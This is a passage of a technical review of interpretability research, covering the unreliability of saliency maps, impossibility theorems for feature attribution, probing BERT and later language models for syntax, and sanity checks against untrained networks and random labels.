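*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) constructs pairs of networks whose differences should not matter. Network 1 classifies handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Network 2 receives the same digits with a constant m added to every image, and its first-layer bias is b₂ = b₁ − w·m instead of b₁, which cancels the shift. The two networks have identical weights, later activations, predictions and gradients.

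With m = −1, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input gave different maps because it multiplies the gradient by pixel values, which the shift had changed. Integrated Gradients gave different maps with an all-zero baseline but identical maps with a black image as the baseline, because the pixel value for black shifts with the data. When the researchers added a chequered pattern instead of a constant shade, the maps differed even with the black baseline, and the pattern appeared in the attributions. They also showed how to build a shift that makes gradient times input produce a chosen picture, and demonstrated it with a hand-drawn cat.

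The algebra holds for any network with biases in its first layer, so the age of these small networks does not weaken it. Whether it counts against Integrated Gradients depends on how the user handles the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists an axiom, affine scale invariance, under which attributions stay the same if the input and the baseline shift together and the model compensates. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom because its formula depends only on the difference between the input and the baseline and on the gradients between them. The attributions can change if a user shifts the data but keeps the old baseline, which is an easy mistake to make because the prediction stays the same.

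Guided Backpropagation passed this test but failed a more basic one. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a three-layer convolutional network with random weights. They proved that if the network has enough filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image), its Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class the user asks about. The plain gradient of the same network is random noise.

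The two blocking rules cause this. For each patch of the image, the rule about the unit's input keeps only filters that resemble the patch at least slightly. The rule about the gradient removes negative multipliers, so the remaining filters add up instead of cancelling out. Averaging many random filters that each slightly resemble a patch produces a copy of the patch. This works because the filters are small. In the experiments, a network with 64 small filters produced a better picture than a network without small filters did, even with 70,000 hidden neurons in the latter.

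For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offer an approximate argument and experiments, not a theorem. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the time, trained filters drop some patches, mainly those without edges, so the Guided Backpropagation map looks like a tidied version of the photograph. Over 10,000 images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more with the plain gradient than with Guided Backpropagation. When the researchers altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", the gradient map changed a great deal and the Guided Backpropagation map hardly at all. The Guided Backpropagation map gets its clarity from the photograph, but viewers are likely to attribute it to the network. Randomisation tests, which repeat an analysis on a network with random weights, also reveal this fault.

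### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that completeness, which was meant to give attributions a firm meaning, interferes with using them to predict how a model would respond to a small change in a feature. This is one of the most common uses of attributions.

It concerns methods that are complete and linear. Complete means here that the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average of f over a baseline distribution, which may be a single input or the whole training set. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. The theorem takes one feature j and asks about the model's behaviour while that feature stays within a distance δ of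 its present value. It rests on two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously over some wider interval around this range, and the baseline has some probability of falling in that interval but outside the range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour within the range, it contains every model that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition when the behaviour in question is itself piecewise linear.

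Now choose any two behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls", and any rule that looks only at the attributions and decides between them. The rule's specificity is its chance of being right on the worst-case model of the first kind, and its sensitivity is the same for the second kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, which ignores the model altogether, scores ½ on both and already reaches this limit. No rule can guarantee anything better.

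A one-feature example shows why. Let x = 0, with a baseline of 1. Model A computes −x. Model B computes x up to 0.2 and then falls in a straight line to −1 at x = 1. Both output 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But slightly increasing x lowers A's output and raises B's. The attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, which is far from the input, and a flexible model can output anything there. The plain gradient is −1 for A and +1 for B, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that, for small enough changes, a rule based on the gradient is always right about whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

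The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this in two ways. For the simple family of models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, they proved that under certain conditions on the baseline, a complete and linear method gets the direction wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and wine origins, and three image datasets. They then tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The networks were small, so the results provide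 little evidence about how often attributions would mislead on today's large models.

People do draw inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

Later summaries often overstate the scope of the result. Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but the main theorem does not cover the gradient, which is not complete, and it concerns only what a user can infer about nearby inputs. A user can still test a feature by running the model on many changed inputs. In one of the paper's examples, about 20,000 runs were enough to check ten pixels for a watermark's influence, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found, provided that the model's output cannot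 change too abruptly.

### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues, who named this the disagreement problem, compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both put the features in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. This median does not show whether the methods agreed on the top few features, which are often all that a user reads.

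A low correlation does not show that any method is wrong either. For the saturated function, the gradient of 0 and the Integrated Gradients value of 1 are both correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change at x = 2 and Integrated Gradients measures the effect of going from 0 to 2. Sarpong and Commey defend attribution on this basis. They argue that it is the narrow task of dividing one prediction among its features, and that asking which method is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Because every method makes assumptions, they say, a study should report its baseline, its treatment of missing features and the other choices behind its numbers, and they offer a ten-item checklist for doing so. They also warn against reading attributions as causes, since what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world is a separate question.

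This narrow reading is a fair reply to the charge that the methods contradict one another, but it gives up much of what made them attractive. A bank customer who sees that income had the largest attribution wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. On the narrow reading, the customer can't learn this from the attribution, even with a full list of assumptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this kind of error as a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what the researcher claims about it.

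A theorem about an attribution method holds for every model that meets its assumptions, so it can guarantee that the attributions sum to the expected total, or rule out an inference from them. It cannot show whether the method misleads on a particular trained network, or whether people will make good decisions using the attributions. How much these limits matter depends on the task. A safety researcher trying to rule out hidden behaviour in a model needs a method that holds up in the worst case, because the behaviour may appear only on inputs unlike any the researcher has examined. An engineer looking for bugs needs only a good lead. Sundararajan and colleagues found such a lead when they applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave. Several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, which made no chemical sense. They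 then inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

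## Probing language models for knowledge of grammar

A feature attribution explains one prediction at a time. The linguists and NLP researchers who studied BERT and its predecessors wanted to know more generally what a network learns about a language without being taught any grammar.

Linguists had a theoretical reason to ask whether language models learn grammar. A verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) presents agreement as a classic example of the principle that sentences are "structures, not strings". People group words into nested phrases, which linguists draw as trees, whereas the networks of the time received a sentence as a plain sequence of words. If such a network could learn agreement from text alone, perhaps a learner does not need trees built in from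 the start.

NLP researchers had a practical reason to probe language models for knowledge of grammar. Most sentences are grammatically simple, so a model can do well on a benchmark by using a rule of thumb, such as making the verb agree with the most recent noun, and still fail on harder sentences.

### Tests of behaviour

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and keep a running memory of it. They took about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each one off just before the verb, and trained a small LSTM on 9% of them to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on only 0.83% of the test sentences. But a version that received only the nouns was wrong on just 4 to 5%, because the subject often stands right next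 to the verb, so high overall accuracy was weak evidence that the LSTM had learned grammar.

The network made more errors on sentences with attractors, which are nouns like "cabinet" that come between the subject and verb and differ from the subject in number. Its error rate rose to about 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and to 17.6% when there were four attractors. A version that received only the nouns got up to 84% of these sentences wrong, so the full network had evidently learned something about structure. However, it relied heavily on small words that mark structure. It got 9.9% of sentences wrong when a word such as "that" introduced the relative clause, but 25% when the word was left out, as it is before "this article" in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

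That network was given the right answers during training, whereas a language model learns only to predict the next word. Researchers can test a language model by checking whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after a plural subject. The one that Linzen and colleagues trained made eight times as many errors as the first network, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Google's much larger model, with about a billion parameters, chose the wrong form 28.5% of the time when there was one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to learn this kind of grammar.

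Later networks soon overturned this conclusion, showing that Linzen and colleagues had mistaken a limit of particular networks for a limit of learning by prediction. According to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, Gulordava and colleagues showed in 2018 that LSTMs trained only to predict the next word chose the right form with high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Rogers and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that BERT also handles agreement, even in meaningless sentences and when distracting clauses come between subject and verb.

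Agreement is only one rule of grammar. To cover more, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, wrote templates for 67 contrasts in English and had a program fill them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words, making 1,000 sentence pairs for each contrast. The two sentences in a pair differ as little as possible, but only one is acceptable. A model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so it needs no extra training, and guessing would score 50%. The best model they tested was GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019:

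| Area of grammar | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Where words like "ever" may appear | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9% | 88.1% |
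| What a question can ask about | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| All 12 areas | | | 81.5% | 88.6% |

A simple model that processes five words at a time scored 61.2% overall, and an LSTM scored 69.8%. The human scores are from individual crowd workers. The majority vote of about twenty workers matched the linguists' labels 96.4% of the time.

The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so any difference in probability must come from the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects to the implausible meanings and to the low variety of sentence structures. The reply does not address variety, and a model that does well on 1,000 sentences from one template may have learned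 something much narrower than the rule.

Behavioural tests can also go beyond grammar. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) borrowed sentences from experiments on how people predict words. One set tests negation by comparing the probabilities of "bird" and "tree" in prompts such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". BERT was very good at linking a noun to its category, but it still gave the category a higher probability when "not" made the sentence false. People show a similar pattern in an electrical brain signal that reflects how expected a word is. Within about 400 milliseconds, the signal still shows "bird" as the more expected word after "not a", although people know that the sentence is false.

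The set has only 72 such sentences, built from 18 nouns and 9 categories. Because many words could truthfully complete "A robin is not a ___", Ettinger did not score BERT's top guess on the negative sentences and only compared the two candidates. *Life after BERT* (2022) later used negation sentences from the same source to test other language models. The BERT result covers two small models from 2018, so it is weak evidence about how current systems handle negation.

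### How a probe works

A behavioural test can reveal what a model does with a sentence, but not where inside the network the relevant information is. For that, researchers train probes on activations. Part-of-speech tagging is the simplest case:

1. Take a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on.
2. Run the sentences through the finished network and save each word's activations at one layer. If BERT has split a word into pieces, average the pieces.
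3. Train a small classifier to predict the tag from those activations alone. The network's own weights stay fixed, because further training could rearrange its activations to suit the task.
4. Measure how often the classifier is right on sentences it did not see in training.

The classifier can be as simple as a weighted sum for each tag t:

score(t) = wₜ·h + bₜ

Here h is the word's list of activations, and training chooses the weights wₜ and the constant bₜ. The probe predicts the tag with the highest score. With 17 tags and BERT's 768 activations per word, the probe has 17 × 768 + 17 = 13,073 numbers to learn, compared with 110 million in BERT. In "The dogs behind the fence are asleep", the probe has to label "fence" a noun, though the word can also be a verb. It receives only the activations for "fence", so if it consistently labels such words correctly, those activations must reflect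 the words around them.

It is easy to read too much into a probe's raw score. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) gave a probe only the word vectors that enter BERT's first layer, which contain no information from context. The probe tagged 89% of words correctly, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that scored 95% on a later layer would have gained only six points from context. Researchers also need to know how a probe does on an untrained network or with random labels, which the next section covers.

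John Hewitt's 2019 blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* contrasts probes with behavioural tests, which make no assumption about how a network achieves what it does. Building a probe requires guessing the form in which the network stores the information, and the result shows only whether a probe of that form can extract it.

### Syntax trees as distances

The best-known syntactic probe is the structural probe. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used it to look for whole syntax trees, in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" is right beside "was" in the sentence but four steps away from it in the tree. "Chef" is one step away because it is the subject. The number of steps between every pair of words is enough to rebuild the tree, since joining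 the words that are one step apart recovers everything except the direction of the links.

Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a way to read these distances off the activations. Their probe is a matrix B that transforms each word's activations h. The squared distance between words i and j is then

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training adjusts B so that, across a hand-parsed corpus, this number is as close as possible to the number of steps between the two words in the parse tree.

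They used the squared distance because it worked better in practice. A word with three dependents shows a geometrical reason for this. In the parse tree, each dependent is one step from the word and two steps from the other dependents. Ordinary distances cannot match this, because two points that are each 1 from a centre and 2 from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. Squared distances can match it if the dependents lie one unit from the word in three perpendicular directions, because the squared distance between any two of them is then 1² + 1² = 2.

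To score the probe on new sentences, Hewitt and Manning linked the words of each sentence into the tree with the smallest total distance. They then counted how many links matched the linguists' tree:

| Activations | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Word vectors without context (ELMo, layer 0) | 26.8% |
| No network: link each word to the next | 48.9% |
| The same word vectors, passed through an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8% |
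| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

ELMo is a language model made of LSTMs, slightly older than BERT. Neither model was trained on parse trees. The probe fails on word vectors without context, so it cannot have learned to parse by itself. The untrained layer is a fair comparison for ELMo, which beats it by about 17 points. The table has no untrained BERT, so BERT's lead over the untrained layer combines the effects of training and a different design.

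The trees are also encoded in relatively few dimensions. BERT-large has 1,024 activations per word, but the probe recovered the trees no better when the transformed space had more than 64 or 128 dimensions.

A more powerful probe would score higher, but Hewitt and Manning wanted to test one strict hypothesis, that a single matrix reveals the tree distance between every pair of words. Still, a probe is hard to distinguish from an ordinary parser. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) argues that the main difference is the researcher's intent, since both are models trained to predict trees. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) also compares the two, and proves that distances and undirected trees determine each other.

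### Attention heads that follow one grammatical relation

Some researchers looked at attention weights instead, because no training is needed to read them. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT's 144 attention heads as a guesser. For every word, the head's guess was the other word to which it gave the most attention. They compared the guesses with hand-parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and with the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed position, such as "the next word". The table lists the best head for each relation:

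| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-position rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the", "a") to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Since these are the best of 144 heads, a small lead over the rule means little, but leads of more than 40 points are unlikely to be luck. The head that does best on direct objects seems to have specialised in them. No head does nearly as well on the relation between subjects and verbs, which agreement depends on, and no head handles syntax as a whole.

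Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) reached much the same conclusion with different methods in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* They found heads that specialized in some syntactic relations, but none that parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline. Both studies found heads for direct objects, but their evidence on subjects, adverbs and adjectives varied.

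Knowledge of grammar may also be spread over several attention heads. Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights of all of BERT's 144 heads, together with ordinary word vectors, and it identified the correct parent in the syntax tree for 77% of words.

Clark and colleagues also found that more than half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 goes to a marker that separates passages of text. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words that are not nouns mostly attend to this marker. Gradients showed that changing the attention to the marker barely affects BERT's output, so they suspect that a head attends to it when the head's function does not apply to the word in question. A large attention weight can therefore have little effect on the output. Experiments that altered the weights were central to the later debate over whether attention weights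 explain predictions at all.

### Whether BERT's layers follow a pipeline

Older language software worked in stages. It tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and identified which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). Tenney and colleagues claimed that BERT's layers handle these tasks in a similar order.

Their method, edge probing, uses one kind of probe for eight tasks. The probe receives the activations for one or two stretches of text, such as "dogs" and "are", and predicts a label for the single stretch or the relation between the two. It receives nothing from the rest of the sentence, so any information it uses about the context must already be in those activations.

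They located each task in two ways. In the first, the probe could use a weighted average of all layers, and the weights it learned showed which layers helped it most. In the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain in score Δ that layer ℓ brought. The "expected layer" is the average layer, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

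If a probe scores 80 before the first layer and 88, 90 and 92 after layers 1, 2 and 3, the gains are 8, 2 and 2. The expected layer is then (1 × 8 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 2) / 12 = 1.5.

On both measures, information about parts of speech came first in the 24-layer BERT-large, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was roughly the same in BERT-base. But most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that shallow statistics are enough to guess many easy cases in the early layers. If so, a task's expected layer depends on both how BERT works and how many easy cases the task's test set contains.

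Individual sentences often broke the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", a probe on the early layers labelled Toronto a place. Later layers gave it the role of the thing being "smoked", and the label then changed to an organisation, the sports team. The old software would have chosen between place and organisation before working out Toronto's role in the sentence.

Other studies disagreed about which layers handle which tasks. Rogers and colleagues cite one that found part-of-speech tagging and the detection of short phrases worked best in the middle layers, not the early ones. Another concluded that the top layers handle meaning, but performance peaked at the last layer on only one of its meaning tasks and near the middle on three. The studies used different sets of tasks, so they do not refute one another, but the order of a stable pipeline should not depend on the choice of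 tasks.

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) most directly challenged the claim that BERT's early layers handle grammar and its late layers handle meaning. Besides the layer, its probe, GridLoc, takes into account a word's position in the sentence, the round of the probe's training and the random seed, which sets the probe's starting point. The paper reported stronger regularities than those by layer and concluded that "pseudo-cognitive appeals to layer depth" may not be the best way to explain BERT. The division between early and late layers is therefore at best a loose average.

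Randomness affects the model as well as the probe. To adapt BERT to a task, researchers add a final layer with random weights and train the model further. Rogers and colleagues report that copies adapted from the same BERT differed significantly in performance, depending on those weights and the order of the training examples. Nearly all the probing results above come from the one BERT-base and one BERT-large that Google released, so they too may partly reflect chance in how each was trained.

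### What the 2020 survey took as settled

Rogers and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020 and considered several findings about syntax well supported. BERT's activations reflect the nested structure of a sentence as well as the order of its words. Probes can recover much of the syntax tree from these activations. They do best in the middle layers, a result that broadly holds across studies with different tasks and methods. Individual attention heads track some syntactic relations, but none contains the whole tree.

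They found weaker evidence that BERT had learned about meaning. It had some information about semantic roles and types of names, but in one study, replacing the names in a text changed 85% of its coreference predictions. BERT was also bad at combining facts. Its answers reflected that people can walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people.

Much of the disagreement was about method. RoBERTa, a retrained and improved version of BERT, did worse than BERT under one way of extracting trees and better under another. Results also depended on the linguistic theory behind the labels. Instead of training a probe, one group hid words and measured how much each word affected BERT's prediction of another. The resulting structure captured some syntax but did not closely resemble linguists' trees.

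The survey overstates at least one result. It reports that BERT's predictions did not change when Ettinger shuffled the words. But on Ettinger's commonsense test, shuffling the words in the first of two sentences cut BERT-large's accuracy from 35.3% to 17.4%.

### Information that is present and information that is used

BERT did badly on negation even though its activations seem to contain syntax. Rogers and colleagues suggested that either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or it does not need that knowledge for its tasks. They thought the second more likely, because an extra round of training on parsing had made little difference to how well BERT did on other tasks.

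A good probe score shows that the probe can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a probe can read from layer 10 that "dogs" is plural. BERT might predict "are" because of that information, or because an earlier layer had already passed the plural to the blank, leaving a copy in layer 10 that no later layer uses. The probe's score would be the same either way. Tenney and colleagues warned of this in their paper, and added that a low score proves little too, since a different probe might succeed. The natural test is to remove the information and see whether the predictions change, as later work on "amnesic probing" did for parts of speech.

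These cautions apply equally outside linguistics. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe note that safety-minded researchers who train simple probes on the activations of large models face the same criticisms, including the lack of evidence about causes. A probe that detects "deception" in a chatbot's activations lacks that evidence too, just like one that detects plurals. In their survey, Barez and colleagues place the high point of probing between 2016 and 2019 and credit it with "a rich catalogue" of information present in activations, but they still think it important to consider what can be concluded from its presence.

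### Larger models, and what linguists do with them

Researchers still use structural probes, now on language models much larger than BERT. Recent work mostly tries to address what the original probe left out.

Distances in the tree do not show the kind of relation between words. In "Dogs chase cats", both nouns are one step from the verb, so the tree does not show who is chasing whom. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) makes this criticism and proposes a Polar Probe, which aims to recover the type and direction of each link as well as its existence. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both probes.

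An overall score can also hide failure on the relations that are hard to find, because a rule that links each word to the next already gets almost half of all links right. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) therefore scores each of 42 grammatical relations separately, at every stage of the network. The probe never learns the names of the relations, so each score measures how well a relation can be read from the activations, not how well a parser would label it. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines structural probes with the expected-layer measure to follow how a syntax tree builds up from one layer to the next.

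Linguists have also extended the behavioural tests to other languages. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses BLiMP alongside similar collections for Chinese and German. The Chinese set covers nine areas of grammar, fewer than the English set, because Mandarin words change their form less.

Other researchers use the networks as models of how children learn a language, which Linzen and colleagues had thought implausible in 2016. BLiMP was among the tests for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. A model of human language learning should get the right answers but also make the mistakes that people make. People are much more likely to get the verb's number wrong when a singular subject is followed by a plural attractor than the other way round. The LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained to predict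 the verb's number showed the same tendency, but much more weakly.

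## Comparisons with untrained models and random labels

Researchers working on saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders each compared their tools' results with an untrained baseline, and in each case some standard results needed little or no learning. Researchers then debated what makes such a comparison fair.

### Saliency maps for randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one block at a time from the output layer down, and recomputed the saliency map for the same image after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged. A map that hardly changes cannot help an engineer debug the network, since it would look much the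 same for a network that does not work.

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They then trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of these images, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They argued that if the map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

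"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how the maps order the pixels. One kept the signs of the values, and the other dropped them, so that a pixel that counted strongly against a class ranked as high as one that counted strongly for it. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the maps.

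| Method | What happened to the map as the weights became random | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | It changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | It changed | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | It stayed the same | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation) | It stayed the same | Fail |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The object stayed visible, but the signed ranking of the pixels collapsed | Mixed |

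The results depend partly on the measure used. On Inception, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that changed least by SSIM, as were Guided Backpropagation's. With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out a bird after several blocks were randomized, and the correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. The correlation between their signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

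A linear model shows why the object stays visible. If its weights are random, the gradient map is white noise. Integrated Gradients multiplies that noise by the difference between the image and the baseline, which gives a noisy copy of the image. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits because the black background gets zero attribution whatever the weights are.

Some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation, also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network with one random 3×3 filter, a ReLU unit at each position, and an output that sums all the units. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around that pixel are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky but changes at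 the edge of a bird's wing, and the gradient changes with it. The map therefore outlines the wing even though the network is untrained, and a viewer who expects the network to have recognised a bird may take the outline as confirmation.

### Objections to the tests

Earlier in 2018, the group had made a broader claim in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, both visually and quantitatively. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped invent, in a note on the paper. They attributed the result to two choices in the analysis of the digits.

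Dropping the signs of the attributions raised the correlation between the maps of the trained and randomised networks, which fell to 0 when the signs were kept. The black background also raised it. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline Integrated Gradients gives all of them exactly 0 in any network. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation, so two lists of unrelated positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 if they have zeros in the same half of their places. When Sundararajan and Taly dropped the signs but counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly the same as for two random lists multiplied by the same image.

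They examined only one method on one set of images and did not claim that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy. The full paper then reported correlations both with and without signs, so the two sides agree on more than later summaries suggest. The signed numbers depend on the weights, but a picture without signs can hide this dependence.

A second objection is to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a reasonable map highlights the digit whether or not the network is trained. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the right map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the group of classes that included espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted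 both objects for the untrained network. For the trained network, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso.

This evidence consists of example pictures from a few artificial tasks, but even one clear case refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. The pictures do not refute the finding by Nie and colleagues that the method's maps barely depend on the class the user asks about, because a network that had learned to ignore baboons could produce a map without the baboon for every class.

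*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in tests that randomise the network's weights. But they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in tests that blur the image regions each method ranks highest and measure the drop in the network's score.

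They gave two reasons why the randomisation test might be misleading. The first is that it rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If a method returns random noise, the covariance is about 0 and the factor is close to 0, which counts as an excellent score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they do well for a reason that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

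The second reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, whether trained or random. Many image networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, so a method could do better on the test only by becoming less faithful. They concluded that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods.

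Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test instead. One version randomises from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

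Here ξ is the entropy of the map's values, which is high when they are spread evenly over many levels. This version does not compare the two maps directly, so a map that changed completely would score 0 if its entropy stayed the same.

The rankings changed a good deal. Under the entropy version, Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was best across all datasets and networks. Purely random attributions usually ranked low, as they should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked even lower. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original and both repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, with the repaired ones usually scoring slightly higher.

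The output of every method in their study changed to some extent when the weights became random, so all of them, including Guided Backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. This use of the test is defensible, but it excludes very little. It would rule out an edge detector, but it does not help an engineer choose among the common methods.

### Probes that memorise

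The comparison is harder with probes than with saliency methods, which apply a fixed formula to the network. A probe trains on thousands of labelled words and may learn the answers from them.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a 2018 experiment by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman in which a part-of-speech probe was almost as accurate on an untrained LSTM as on a trained one. The untrained network's random weights still preserved the identity of each word, so the probe could learn from its own training data that "table" is usually a noun. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probe fewer labelled sentences, it was clearly more accurate on the trained network, which suggests that the trained network's activations let the probe learn general rules instead of one word at a time.

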